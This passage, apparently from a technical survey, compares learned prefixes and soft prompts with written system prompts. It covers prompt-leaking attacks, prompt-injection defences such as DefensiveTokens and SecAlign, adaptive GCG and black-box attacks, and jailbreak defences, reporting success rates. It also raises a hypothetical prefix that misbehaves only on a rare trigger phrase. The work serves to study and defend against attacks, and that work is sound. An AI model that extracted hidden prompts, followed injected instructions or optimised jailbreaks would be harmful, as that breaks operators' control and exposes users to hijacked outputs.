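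### Questions that have nothing to do with the prefix

A document in the context can distract a model from an unrelated question, but a prefix trained on that document distracts it more. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested models loaded with prefixes trained on patient records, research papers or a grammar book. The models became worse at general knowledge questions and at following simple instructions, and they often answered from the document even though it was irrelevant. When asked for the Dalai Lama's birth year, a model with the patient-record prefix quoted a sentence that was not in the records and answered 1955 instead of 1935.

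Models with a trained prefix also rarely declined to answer when the document lacked the information. Laguna and colleagues asked 50 questions about other documents of the same kind, so the loaded document did not contain the answers. Models with a trained prefix declined at most 10% of the time, compared with 36% to 98% for models with the full text, no text, or a selection of the text's original keys and values.

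These results look worse than the small drop on MMLU that Eyuboglu and colleagues found. Laguna and colleagues used a wider range of tests and checked the model's written reasoning for material from the document, which may not show up in an accuracy score. They attribute the failure to the training data, because every example was about the document and nothing in the loss penalized changes to other answers.

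Adding examples of ordinary requests to the training data helps greatly. For these examples, the teacher is the frozen model with no document, so the prefix is trained to have no effect. Making such examples just 1% of the training tokens brought a visible improvement, and Laguna and colleagues recommend 5%. Another solution is to compare each incoming question with the training questions and remove the prefix when they are too different. This check kept the prefix for more than 90% of relevant questions and removed it for more than 90% of unrelated ones.

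Laguna and colleagues inserted a one-sentence written instruction between the prefix and the question, telling the model to use the document only when it was relevant. This didn't reliably improve accuracy on unrelated questions.

A safety patch faces a similar risk. Customers would keep it loaded for every request, and most requests would have nothing to do with toxicity or harm. The two-stage training used by Arif and colleagues drew on prompts from the area each patch was meant to fix, much as Cartridges are trained only on questions about their document. Adding ordinary requests to the training data would be a simple precaution, and testing the patch on such requests would show whether it is needed.

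### What an auditor can learn from the vectors

Anyone can read a system prompt and object to a sentence in it, but a soft prompt is a table of numbers that doesn't translate well back into words. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that trained soft prompts lie far from any text in the embedding space, so finding the nearest word to each vector is of little use and often returns the word from which training started.

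An auditor can still study what the vectors do. Because the model's weights are frozen, the auditor can run the same input with and without the prefix and attribute any difference in the output probabilities to the prefix. The auditor can also measure how much of each head's attention goes to the prefix, inspect the training examples, or repeat the training and check that the result behaves the same. A written prompt needs similar tests, since its wording shows what the developer wanted but not what the model will do.

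Testing can miss problems if the auditor doesn't choose the right inputs. Cartridges looked excellent until someone tested them on unrelated questions. Automatic scoring can miss problems too. Laguna and colleagues asked a model for a short biography of "John Doe" that used no commas and highlighted three sections. With the patient-record prefix loaded, the biography included pancreatic cancer and a course of chemotherapy. It still passed the automatic check, which covered only the name, the commas and the highlighting. A prefix could also work normally on every input except those containing one rare phrase, which an auditor would be unlikely to try.

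In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) tracked the keys and values of document prefixes during training. The values often changed ten times as much as the keys. Diaz proposes that the keys act as a stable routing system, which determines where the model attends, while the values hold the compressed document.

To test this, Diaz started two prefixes from the same text and trained them on different documents, then replaced the keys of the one trained on patient records with the keys of the other. Out of 200 multiple-choice questions about the patients, Llama 3.1 8B answered 76 correctly with the original keys and 68 with the replacements. Llama 3.2 3B went from 60 to 57, and Qwen3 4B from 71 to 57. All three still did better than with no prefix.

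With the borrowed keys, Llama 3.1 8B's total fell only from 76 correct answers to 68, but just 34 of those 68 were among the original 76. That overlap is more than chance would produce, but the keys are clearly not fully interchangeable. Part of their similarity comes from the shared starting text. Diaz's results give an auditor a reason to look at the values first, but not a way to read what the values contain.

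If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital can delete the lines about them from a written prompt. Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive details are hard to find or remove in a learned prefix's keys and values, and that nobody knows how much of a document someone could extract from them.

### Whether a hidden prompt stays hidden

Many companies treat their system prompts as trade secrets, but users can often get the model to repeat them. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the applications revealed their system prompts. About half of the leaked prompts included an instruction to keep them secret, and 1.6% contained passwords or similar credentials, such as the key to a paid mapping service.

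A soft prompt has no wording for the model to repeat. Yang and colleagues tested PromptObfuscation, an existing method that replaces the written system prompt with a soft prompt trained to produce the same behaviour. They also tested SysVec, which replaces the written prompt with a steering vector added in the model's middle layers. Their own method, AREA, keeps the written prompt and a written instruction not to reveal it, then adds a soft prompt after them.

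They used 50 system prompts based on real applications. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt leaked under attack and how useful the answers to ordinary questions were:

| What the model receives | Llama 2 7B: leakage | Llama 2 7B: usefulness | Llama 3.1 8B: leakage | Llama 3.1 8B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt with secrecy instruction | 4.73 | 7.29 | 6.14 | 7.64 |
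| Soft prompt only (PromptObfuscation) | 1.14 | 4.34 | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| Steering vector only (SysVec) | 1.08 | 3.98 | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| Written prompt with secrecy instruction and soft prompt (AREA) | 1.57 | 6.53 | 1.40 | 7.13 |

Replacing the written prompt with a soft prompt nearly eliminated leakage but made the answers much less useful. Yang and colleagues think the soft prompt learned from too few examples to capture everything in the original. A system prompt can contain dozens of rules, some of which matter only in rare situations that the training questions never cover. Some of the reduction in leakage may reflect this lost information, since a soft prompt can't leak a rule it never learned.

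AREA avoids most of this loss because the model can still read the original rules. Yang and colleagues designed it after finding that the first token of the answer attended less to the secrecy instruction and more to the attacker's message in successful attacks than in failed ones. They therefore trained the soft prompt to increase attention to the instruction in the last layer. Two other training objectives taught it to make the model answer extraction attempts with a fixed refusal and to leave ordinary answers unchanged. The refusal objective could account for much of the improvement without any shift in attention.

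AREA also withstood several adaptive attacks, but not the strongest one. In that attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt used to attack AREA, and the researchers selected the most promising attempts by comparing the answers with the real system prompt. After 90 rounds, the answers' similarity in meaning to the hidden prompt reached about 0.67, roughly the level of an undefended application, although most were paraphrases rather than exact copies. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what a real attack would likely achieve.

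Keeping a prompt's wording secret doesn't stop others from copying the behaviour it produces. In the first stage of training, Arif and colleagues taught a patch to imitate another model using only that model's answers. A competitor could likewise collect an application's answers and train a copy without seeing the prompt.

Yang and colleagues studied attempts to extract a prompt, which differ from attempts to override it. A later chapter compares defensive wording with DefensiveTokens, soft prompts trained to make models ignore instructions hidden in data.

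### Training, installing and revising each kind

Writing a system prompt requires only access to the system-prompt field, whereas training a learned prefix requires the model's weights, or at least a service that computes gradients through them. Customers of a closed model therefore depend on its provider for learned prefixes. For this reason, Yang and colleagues assume that the defender is the platform operator. In Arif and colleagues' scheme, the company trains the patch and customers only install it.

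Installing a prefix requires software that accepts vectors. Servers that already store and reuse KV caches can load a Cartridge with few changes, since it has the same form as any other cached text. Tools built on top of models are often less flexible. AgentScope, a framework for building AI agents, accepted only ordinary tokens when Yang and colleagues tried their method in it, so they had to convert their soft prompts into tokens. SysVec could not run in AgentScope.

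The converted prompts from PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mainly had to keep up a persona, but not that of an agent with many detailed rules or one that looked up information in a database. Those from AREA kept all three agents working about as well as before. The agents ran on text tokens, so the test is weak evidence of how the original vectors would have performed.

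A written prompt can be moved to another model, although the new model may follow it differently, whereas trained vectors usually can't be moved. A soft prompt for Llama 2 7B doesn't fit GPT-OSS-20B, whose embeddings are shorter. It would fit Llama 3 8B, but that model's weights would turn the same vectors into different keys and values. Arif and colleagues call soft prompts "architecture-agnostic", which is true of the method but not of a finished soft-prompt patch. They trained each patch on the model that would use it, with a teacher of the same architecture. A developer can reuse the training data to train a new prefix for a new model. If a model's weights are updated, any existing prefix needs to be tested again and possibly retrained.

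A developer can revise a system prompt by changing one sentence, and the change takes effect with the next conversation. The developer should still test it, because small edits can have unexpected effects. Changing a learned prefix requires training again. On one H200 processor, PromptObfuscation took 31 to 39 minutes per system prompt on the two Llama models, and AREA took about 9. If a single Cartridge covers a whole collection, correcting one document requires retraining on all of them, whereas separate Cartridges let the developer replace only the one for the corrected document.

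Developers can also combine patches, but the order matters. Arif and colleagues placed their toxicity and gender-bias patches one after the other in Llama 2 7B. Gendered words appeared in 5.6% of sentences with the toxicity patch first and 28% with the gender-bias patch first, compared with 34% for the unpatched model. Neither order produced any toxic continuations. System prompts can contain conflicting instructions too, but a reader can usually spot the conflict and decide which rule should take precedence. Developers also train models to give system messages special authority, as discussed in a later chapter.

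## Soft prompts trained to ignore instructions hidden in data

A recruiter can add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions hidden in CVs. Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Begging*, call this "begging" and consider it easy to defeat. They suggest training a soft prompt instead. Each training example would contain a clean prompt, a copy with an attack inserted, and the model's output for both. The developer would train the soft prompt until the model gave the clean output for the corrupted prompt. Different soft prompts could handle different attacks, and a filter could choose among them.

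Ostermann and colleagues proposed soft begging but ran no experiments. They conjectured that trained vectors would always control a model more effectively than text. The attention formula gives no reason to expect this, because it scores keys from both in the same way. A year later, another group tested a very similar method. Their soft prompt stopped nearly all attacks fixed in advance, but text optimised against it still got through about half the time.

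### Training five vectors against injections

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an honest user and hostile data. The attacker can put an instruction into the data and knows the user's instruction, the role markers and the trained vectors, but can't change them. An attack succeeds if the model responds to the injected instruction, even if it also does what the user asked.

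In their scheme, the company that provides a model trains the vectors, called DefensiveTokens, and publishes them with it. Developers place them ahead of the input when security matters. When they leave them out, the model behaves exactly as before. Training has four steps:

1. Take 51,000 examples from Cleaned Alpaca, a public set of instructions, some of which come with data to work on.
2. Record the frozen model's own answer to each example and use it as the target.
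3. Leave half of the examples unchanged. Insert an injection into the data of the other half, choosing between two types with equal probability.
4. Put five random vectors in front of the input and train them for one pass through the examples.

The loss is the likelihood loss from an earlier chapter:

$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\log p_\theta\left(f_\theta(x) \mid P, \tilde{x}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the five vectors, $x$ is the clean input and $f_\theta(x)$ is the frozen model's answer to it. The training input $\tilde{x}$ is either $x$ or $x$ with an injection. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a CV that contains a hidden order to approve the candidate, the target is the model's summary of the same CV without the order. Including clean examples discourages changes to ordinary answers, and using the model's own answers as targets preserves its style.

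For the Llama models, the five vectors contain $5 \times 4096 = 20{,}480$ numbers. Training takes about an hour on four A100 processors.

Most of this recipe comes from StruQ, an earlier defence that trains the model's weights. StruQ separates instructions from data with special markers, then fine-tunes the model on the same kind of mix of clean and attacked examples. SecAlign, a later defence, replaces the likelihood loss with a preference loss that trains the model to prefer answers that follow the user over answers that follow the injection.

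For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained StruQ both on all the weights and as a LoRA, and they trained SecAlign as a LoRA. The LoRAs changed the query and value matrices, about 0.34% of the weights. The StruQ LoRA is the closest match for DefensiveTokens because it uses the same examples and loss and differs only in what gets trained.

### Results against fixed attacks

The tests used five benchmarks and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. In AlpacaFarm, every injection is an instruction to print the same word, and the score is the highest attack success rate among three phrasings. SEP and TaskTracker use many different injected requests, and TaskTracker also varies their position in the data. CyberSecEval2 is a small collection of varied cases. In InjecAgent, the model calls software tools, and the injection is an instruction in one tool's output to call a harmful tool. None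 of the test instructions or injections appeared in training.

Chen and colleagues also tried three written defences. "Reminder" tells the model not to follow instructions in the data, and "Sandwich" repeats the user's task after the data. The third used TextGrad, in which another language model rewrote a defensive system prompt over 150 rounds, guided by scores for security and quality.

The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the four models:

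| Benchmark (number of tests) | No defence | Reminder | Sandwich | TextGrad | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (208) | 74.6 | 58.5 | 68.4 | 52.7 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| SEP (9,100) | 79.6 | 73.6 | 64.3 | 49.1 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 14.0 |
| TaskTracker (31,000) | 27.0 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 20.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
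| CyberSecEval2 (55) | 40.5 | 32.7 | 39.6 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| InjecAgent (1,000) | 26.6 | 33.3 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Five trained vectors did far better than any written defence and about as well as weight training on most benchmarks. On TaskTracker, the largest, their attack success rate was 0.24%, compared with 0.20% to 0.51% for the three weight-trained defences. Differences this small mean little. On Llama 3 8B, TextGrad and all the trained defences scored between 0.18% and 0.27%, so a few cases may count as successes regardless of the defence.

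The vectors barely affected the quality of ordinary answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the average win rate against GPT-4's answers stayed at about 29.7%, and a similar measure on the SEP data fell from 52.3% to 51.1%. TextGrad's prompts gave much less predictable results. The one for Llama 3 8B reduced the ASR on AlpacaFarm to zero, but it also made the model almost useless on SEP, where its win rate fell from 50.0% to 1.1%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the TextGrad prompt left the ASR at 97.6%.

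The weakest result for DefensiveTokens in the agentic test was also on Qwen2.5. The vectors reduced its ASR on InjecAgent only from 23.5% to 15.8%, while the StruQ LoRA reduced it to 2.1% and even the Sandwich prompt reduced it to 11.7%. InjecAgent's very long prompts should reduce the vectors' share of attention, but length alone can't explain the result, because the vectors for Llama 3.1 8B cut its ASR on the same benchmark from 33.0% to 0.6%, lower than the StruQ LoRA's 3.9%. A developer who wants to use DefensiveTokens with an agent would have to test them on the model the agent runs on.

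### An attacker with gradients

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker with white-box access, who can compute gradients with the DefensiveTokens in place and so adapt the attack to the defence. The attack used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that uses these gradients to choose a string of tokens to add to the injection. On AlpacaFarm, DefensiveTokens reduced the average attack success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%. TextGrad's prompts reduced it to about 69%, while Reminder and Sandwich gave no protection, with rates of 98% and nearly 100%.

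| Model | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, LoRA | StruQ, all weights | SecAlign, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| Falcon3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% | 64.9% |

On the two Llama models, weight training resisted this attack much better than DefensiveTokens did. That fits the limit described in an earlier chapter, that a prefix has little control over how a head divides its attention among the content tokens. But DefensiveTokens beat both LoRAs on Falcon3, so this limit can't be the whole explanation. No defence in the table did well on Falcon3 or Qwen2.5.

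These figures are also a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, because they come from one algorithm with one simple goal. A later chapter covers stronger adaptive attacks, including those on SecAlign, and defences that gate attention directly.

### Number, placement and size of the vectors

One vector is enough for some models, but others need several. On AlpacaFarm, a single vector lowered the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 69.2% to 0.5%, which is one success in 208 tests. Falcon3's rate fell only from 84.6% to 70.2% with one vector, but dropped to 4.8% with five and 0.5% with twenty. Qwen2.5's rate fell from 93.3% to 38.9% with one and 1.0% with five, then rose slightly to 2.9% with twenty. Chen and colleagues chose five because it worked reasonably well for all four models.

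The position of the vectors affects answer quality more than security. With the vectors trained at the end of Llama 3.1's input, no attack succeeded, but the win rate fell from 29.1% to between 5.1% and 14.6%, depending on the number of vectors. With the vectors at the start, the win rate stayed above 28%.

Later tokens can attend to vectors at the start of the input, so these vectors can affect how the model processes the instruction and the data as well as how it writes the answer. Vectors at the end, like those Li and Liang placed after the table, can affect only the answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that vectors at the start work better because they can attend to all the tokens that follow, but the causal mask prevents this.

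Random starting values worked better than real words, although Li and Liang, and later Lester and colleagues, found the opposite for ordinary tasks. With one vector on Llama 3.1, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time when the vector started with random values and 7.7% of the time when it started as the embedding of a space. With twenty vectors, no attack succeeded with either starting point, but the win rate was 29.0% with random values and 25.9% with spaces. Starting from the words of a written security instruction did no better than starting from spaces.

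Chen and colleagues link this to the size of the vectors. The absolute values of a vector's 4,096 entries add up to an average of 34 for tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary and 4,332 for DefensiveTokens. They suggest that large vectors are easier to optimise and that no words could have a similar effect.

But most of that size comes from the starting values. Each entry starts as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, whose average absolute value is about 0.8, so the absolute values in an untrained vector already sum to about $0.8 \times 4096 \approx 3{,}270$. Training increased this by only about a third. Llama models also rescale each vector before computing its keys and values, so a vector a hundred times larger doesn't get keys a hundred times larger. Its size mainly makes its direction harder for later layers to change, because what they add is small by comparison. The size difference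 is therefore weak evidence that words couldn't do the same job. The failure of TextGrad's prompts is better evidence, though it covers only one search method.

The choice of loss also mattered. Training the vectors with SecAlign's preference loss stopped every attack on Llama 3.1, but the win rate fell to 18.7% with one vector, 26.8% with five and 19.6% with twenty. A LoRA trained with the same loss had a win rate of 27.5%. Chen and colleagues think this loss, which rewards the right answer and penalises the wrong one, is too hard a goal for a few vectors.

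Training is also sensitive to the learning rate, as it was for Li and Liang. With five vectors, the ASR was 23.6% at a rate of 0.01, 0.5% at 0.1 and 3.4% at 1. Results were fairly stable at the recommended rate, with ASRs on SEP between 1.5% and 4.2% across five runs on Llama 3.1.

### Dropping the sentence along with the instruction

A model that doesn't follow an injected instruction may have treated it as data or skipped it. Both count as successes for the defence when measured by attack success rate (ASR). *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates product reviews into Spanish. One review includes an instruction to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A good translation includes that instruction in Spanish, but the user is unlikely to notice if it is missing, because the rest reads well.

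Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark called SecFid to tell these cases apart. In one test, the model has to list every university in a document, and the injection asks which state Stanford University is in. If the answer includes "California", the model followed the injection. If "Stanford University" appears in the list, the model treated the question as data. If neither appears, the model ignored it. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing, and the benchmark has 1,168 examples in total.

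| Model and defence | Followed | Ignored | Treated as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no defence | 32.2% | 18.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DefensiveTokens | 3.1% | 56.5% | 31.8% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can follow an injection and also treat it as data, and some answers fit none of the categories.

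DefensiveTokens again almost eliminated the fixed attacks in tests by a different group. But both models ignored the injected sentence more than half the time, and treated it as data less often than without a defence. On the examples where the undefended Llama model had followed the injection, DefensiveTokens made it treat the sentence as data 27% of the time and ignore it 60%. With SecAlign, the figures were 54% and 37%.

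The training data probably explains part of this. Whenever a training example for DefensiveTokens contains an injection, the target is an answer written without it, so the vectors can lower the loss by making the model skip anything that resembles an instruction. This can't explain the whole difference from SecAlign, because SecAlign also trains the model to prefer answers that ignore the injection.

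Weight-trained defences can also learn crude cues of this kind. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) reports that fine-tuned models given two harmless tasks in one input often refused the second more than half the time, and in some cases up to 90% of the time, although they handled it correctly when it came alone. Adding a single word that was common in attacks raised refusal rates by 40% to 50%.

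*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) varies the position of the injection during training, so that the model can't succeed just by ignoring the last sentence. It also trains on the model's own answers, as the DefensiveTokens method does.

Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer treating an injection as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over following it. On editing tasks, which they left out of training, the model treated the injection as data 80.6% of the time, up from 43.2%, and followed it less than 1% of the time. They trained a LoRA-sized or larger set of weights with a preference loss. Such a loss might not work for a soft prompt of five vectors, since SecAlign's loss worked badly for DefensiveTokens. It would be simpler to keep the likelihood loss and add target outputs that retain the instruction-like sentence as data.

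How much a dropped sentence matters depends on the application. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a suspicious sentence would hijack the model, $C_{\text{hijack}}$ the cost if it does, and $C_{\text{drop}}$ the cost of losing a harmless sentence. Hermon and colleagues show that dropping the sentence is the better choice when

$$\pi > \frac{C_{\text{drop}}}{C_{\text{drop}} + C_{\text{hijack}}}$$

If an agent can move money and a hijack would do 99 times as much harm as losing a legitimate sentence, it should drop any sentence with more than a 1% chance of being an attack. For a translator, where losing a legitimate sentence does three times as much harm as a hijack, the threshold is 75%. With DefensiveTokens, the developer can't set a threshold and can only turn the defense on or off. That is more flexible than permanently changing the weights, but a translation service would often be right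 to leave the tokens off.

### Replications in other languages and a harder task

Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina trained five DefensiveTokens for each of three models on medical questions in Portuguese, then tested the vectors with injections in five languages. They reported the work in *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models* at a Brazilian security conference in 2026.

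| Model | Portuguese: without, with | English: without, with | Spanish: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6%, 3.5% | 99.2%, 1.7% | 44.3%, 0.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.4%, 3.9% | 9.9%, 1.2% | 4.5%, 0.5% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 53.6%, 18.5% | 67.0%, 15.4% | 61.1%, 26.0% |

The protection carried over to languages absent from the training data, so the vectors captured more than a list of Portuguese phrases. It was much weaker on Phi-4 Mini, where between 15% and 26% of attacks still worked in every language. Apart from the new languages, the test was fairly easy, because the same seven types of attack appeared in training and testing, and every test injection was a request for the same word. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues measured only the ASR, so we can't tell from their results whether the medical answers got worse.

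In a doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested the method on a more complicated task. A model read several people's opinions on a policy question and wrote a statement of the group's consensus. Each attack replaced one opinion with an injection. With an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, the injection changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases. When the model was preference-trained for the task and given either twenty DefensiveTokens or a version of SecAlign, the rate was still 46% to 47%.

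This result probably reflects the model's poor counting more than any failure of DefensiveTokens to stop the injections. In the same experiment, the model changed its position almost as often (47.7%) when a separate detector had found and removed 99.3% of the injections. Gudiño-Rosero notes that ordinary models are bad at the counting needed to apply a majority rule. Training the model to count the opinions before writing accounted for most of a further fall to 20.2%.

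### How much a near-zero static ASR is worth

AlpacaFarm allows the cleanest comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks, because Chen and colleagues used the same 208 inputs and target word for both. With DefensiveTokens, the average ASR was 1.7% for fixed attacks and 48.8% for GCG. On Qwen2.5, the rates were 1.0% and 73.6%. GCG succeeded more often on Qwen2.5 than on Falcon3, but a developer who saw only the fixed attacks would have thought Qwen2.5 safer, because Falcon3's ASR for those was 4.8%.

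In the fixed tests, the vectors generalised to requests, positions and languages that were not in their training data. They should therefore stop much of the generic injected text that someone might put on a web page to catch any model that reads it. An attacker targeting one particular system can do better, even without gradients.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on tool-using agents with attackers who could only observe the outcome and revise their text. Counting only the most successful attack on each defence, the average attack success rate on a small Qwen3 model was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 points. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, also found that adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones, and that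 defences which worked on one benchmark often failed on others. Chen and colleagues used only GCG in their adaptive test of DefensiveTokens, so their results don't show how well it would resist these black-box attackers.

Their plan to publish the vectors alongside the model also gives attackers what they need for GCG. A company with a closed model could add the vectors on its own servers and keep them secret, though attacks developed on open models might still work against it.

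## Prefixes trained against hostile users

DefensiveTokens are designed for an honest user and untrustworthy data, which appear in different parts of the input. When the user may be the attacker, harmless and harmful requests appear in the same part, so a prefix has to separate them by content. As with the safety patches of Arif and colleagues, refusing everything would stop every attack, so a fair test also has to measure how the model responds to harmless requests.

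### Classifiers fooled by small changes

Early work on the problem used classifiers. Yang and Liu (*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, 2022) trained ten-position prefixes that made GPT-2 judge film reviews, sort news by topic, and decide how two sentences relate logically. Small changes to the input often changed the label. GPT-2 rated the review "One from the heart" as positive, but as negative once two words were misspelled.

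Their defence trains a second prefix while the classifier is in use:

1. Run the classifier on its training data and keep the examples it gets right. In each of the lowest three layers, record the vector at the position where the model predicts the label.
2. Find the few directions along which these vectors vary most.
3. For each new batch of inputs, add an extra prefix to the original one and adjust it until the batch's vectors lie close to those directions.

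The third step minimises

$$\sum_{j} \left\| H_j \left(I - Q_j\right) \right\|^2$$

where $H_j$ contains the batch's vectors at layer $j$ and $Q_j$ projects them onto the chosen directions. The sum measures what the projection leaves out. It needs no labels, so the defence works on inputs whose right answer nobody knows.

The table gives accuracy with the original prefix and then with the extra one:

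| Change to the input | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5%, 92.6% | 86.4%, 86.5% | 72.5%, 72.7% |
| Replaced words | 16.6%, 50.4% | 43.0%, 53.9% | 25.5%, 34.7% |
| Replaced characters | 1.9%, 44.7% | 24.6%, 24.9% | 29.7%, 33.6% |
| Rewritten sentences | 31.6%, 58.5% | 43.2%, 48.4% | 42.5%, 43.4% |
| Mixed words and characters | 8.8%, 46.7% | 43.2%, 51.8% | 32.9%, 36.6% |
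| Same phrase before every input | 5.1%, 85.7% | 52.2%, 76.5% | 30.2%, 71.0% |

The extra prefix helped most against a fixed phrase placed before every input. Part of that gain depended on processing several inputs together. With one film review at a time, accuracy under this attack was 73.1%.

All five attacks were existing methods, not designed to defeat this defence. An adaptive attacker might exploit a gap in the loss. The chosen directions come from correctly classified examples of every label, so a positive review's vector could lie close to them and still resemble a negative review's.

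Yang and Liu also tried training the original prefix on altered film reviews. When they trained it only on reviews with replaced words, accuracy against that attack rose from 48.1% after 20 passes through the data to 56.6% after 100, while accuracy against replaced characters fell from 42.1% to 23.0%.

### Training a defence and an attack in turn

A chatbot's prefix has to produce refusals as well as correct labels. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, trained 15 text tokens that the deployer puts before the user's request. During training, the procedure alternates between improving an attack string and improving the defence. The defence $D$ minimises

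$$\lambda\, \mathcal{L}(\text{answer} \mid D, \text{harmless request}) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}(\text{refusal} \mid D, \text{harmful request}, A)$$

where $A$ is the current attack string, $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood loss and $\lambda$ sets the importance of harmless requests. Training used 25 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into a search engine.

The average attack success rate (ASR) across five types of static attack fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna 7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2 7B. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by only 0.3 points on each model.

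The trained tokens are meaningless to a reader, but they are text, so unlike a soft prompt, they also work on models with secret weights, which accept only text. Mo and colleagues trained one set of tokens on two Vicuna models and used it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average attack success rate fell from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4, while MMLU scores fell by 3.8 and 1.5 points, respectively.

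Mo and colleagues argue that resisting an attacker with full knowledge of the system is an ideal rather than a practical goal. They still tested the defence against such an attacker, using four of the attack types. With the defence, the average attack success rate rose from about 2% for static attacks to 25% for adaptive ones on Vicuna, and from 1% to 12% on Llama 2. Both adaptive rates are still about a third of the rates without a defence.

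In *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much less protection. They tested the method on Llama 2 7B against nine types of attack, and the average ASR fell only from 9.6% to 8.7%, while the MMLU score dropped by 12 points. Two other published defences also lowered the MMLU score by more than ten points on the same model, so the drop may be partly due to how Obidov and colleagues ran the test. The difference in ASR between the two papers is harder to dismiss, and they don't give enough detail to explain it.

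### Text placed after the request

In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for a defence that people could read. They start from a written prompt and repeatedly replace words, swap sentences and have a language model rewrite them. They keep versions that make the model more likely to refuse jailbreaks and to answer harmless questions normally. The deployer adds the final text after the user's request.

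| Model | Static ASR: without, with | Adaptive ASR: with | Win rate on ordinary requests: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.5%, 3.8% | 15.9% | 81.4%, 83.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.5%, 2.0% | 46.9% | 90.3%, 75.1% |

The static and adaptive averages cover slightly different attacks, but the individual results on Mistral leave little doubt that adapting to the defence helps the attacker. Two of the attacks use another language model to keep rewriting the request. Their ASRs were 4% and 2% when the attacker prepared the requests on the undefended model, and both rose to 84% when the attacker could query the defended one. These attacks need no access to the weights, so keeping the defence text secret wouldn't have prevented them.

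Xiong and colleagues also trained versions of the text for Llama 2 that go before the request. Averaged over three starting texts, an adaptive gradient-based attack succeeded 57% of the time with the trained text before the request and 15% of the time with it after. Win rates were 73.1% with the text before the request and 76.1% with it after.

The causal mask may explain the difference. Text placed before the request has the same keys and values whatever the user asks. If the same text comes after the request, its keys and values in later layers change with the request. The pattern was different in DefensiveTokens, where vectors at the end of the input stopped injections but made ordinary answers much worse. The best position may therefore depend on whether the defence uses words or free vectors, and on what it has to learn.

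Reading the prefixes explains little about why they stop jailbreaks. The best prefix for Llama 2 was "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question," which contains nothing about safety. The one for Mistral tells the model to begin with an apology if the question concerns "defective components".

### Two opposed soft prompts

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, trained two soft prompts for each model. The loss for the first, the safeguarding prompt, rewards refusing harmful instructions and answering harmless ones normally, and penalises complying with harmful ones. The second, the adversarial prompt, is trained to make the model comply with every instruction. Training takes a few minutes and uses 600 answers to 200 instructions.

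The deployer runs the model twice for every token, once with each soft prompt before the user's request, and combines the two sets of scores:

$$z = z_{\text{safe}} - \gamma\, z_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $z$ is a token's score before the final softmax, and $\gamma$ works best at about 0.4 or 0.5. Suppose the safeguarding prompt gives "Sorry" a score of 3.0 and "Sure" a score of 3.2, so the model would narrowly choose to comply. If the adversarial prompt gives them 1.0 and 4.0, then with $\gamma = 0.5$ the combined scores are 2.5 and 1.2, and the answer starts with "Sorry". (The numbers are invented.)

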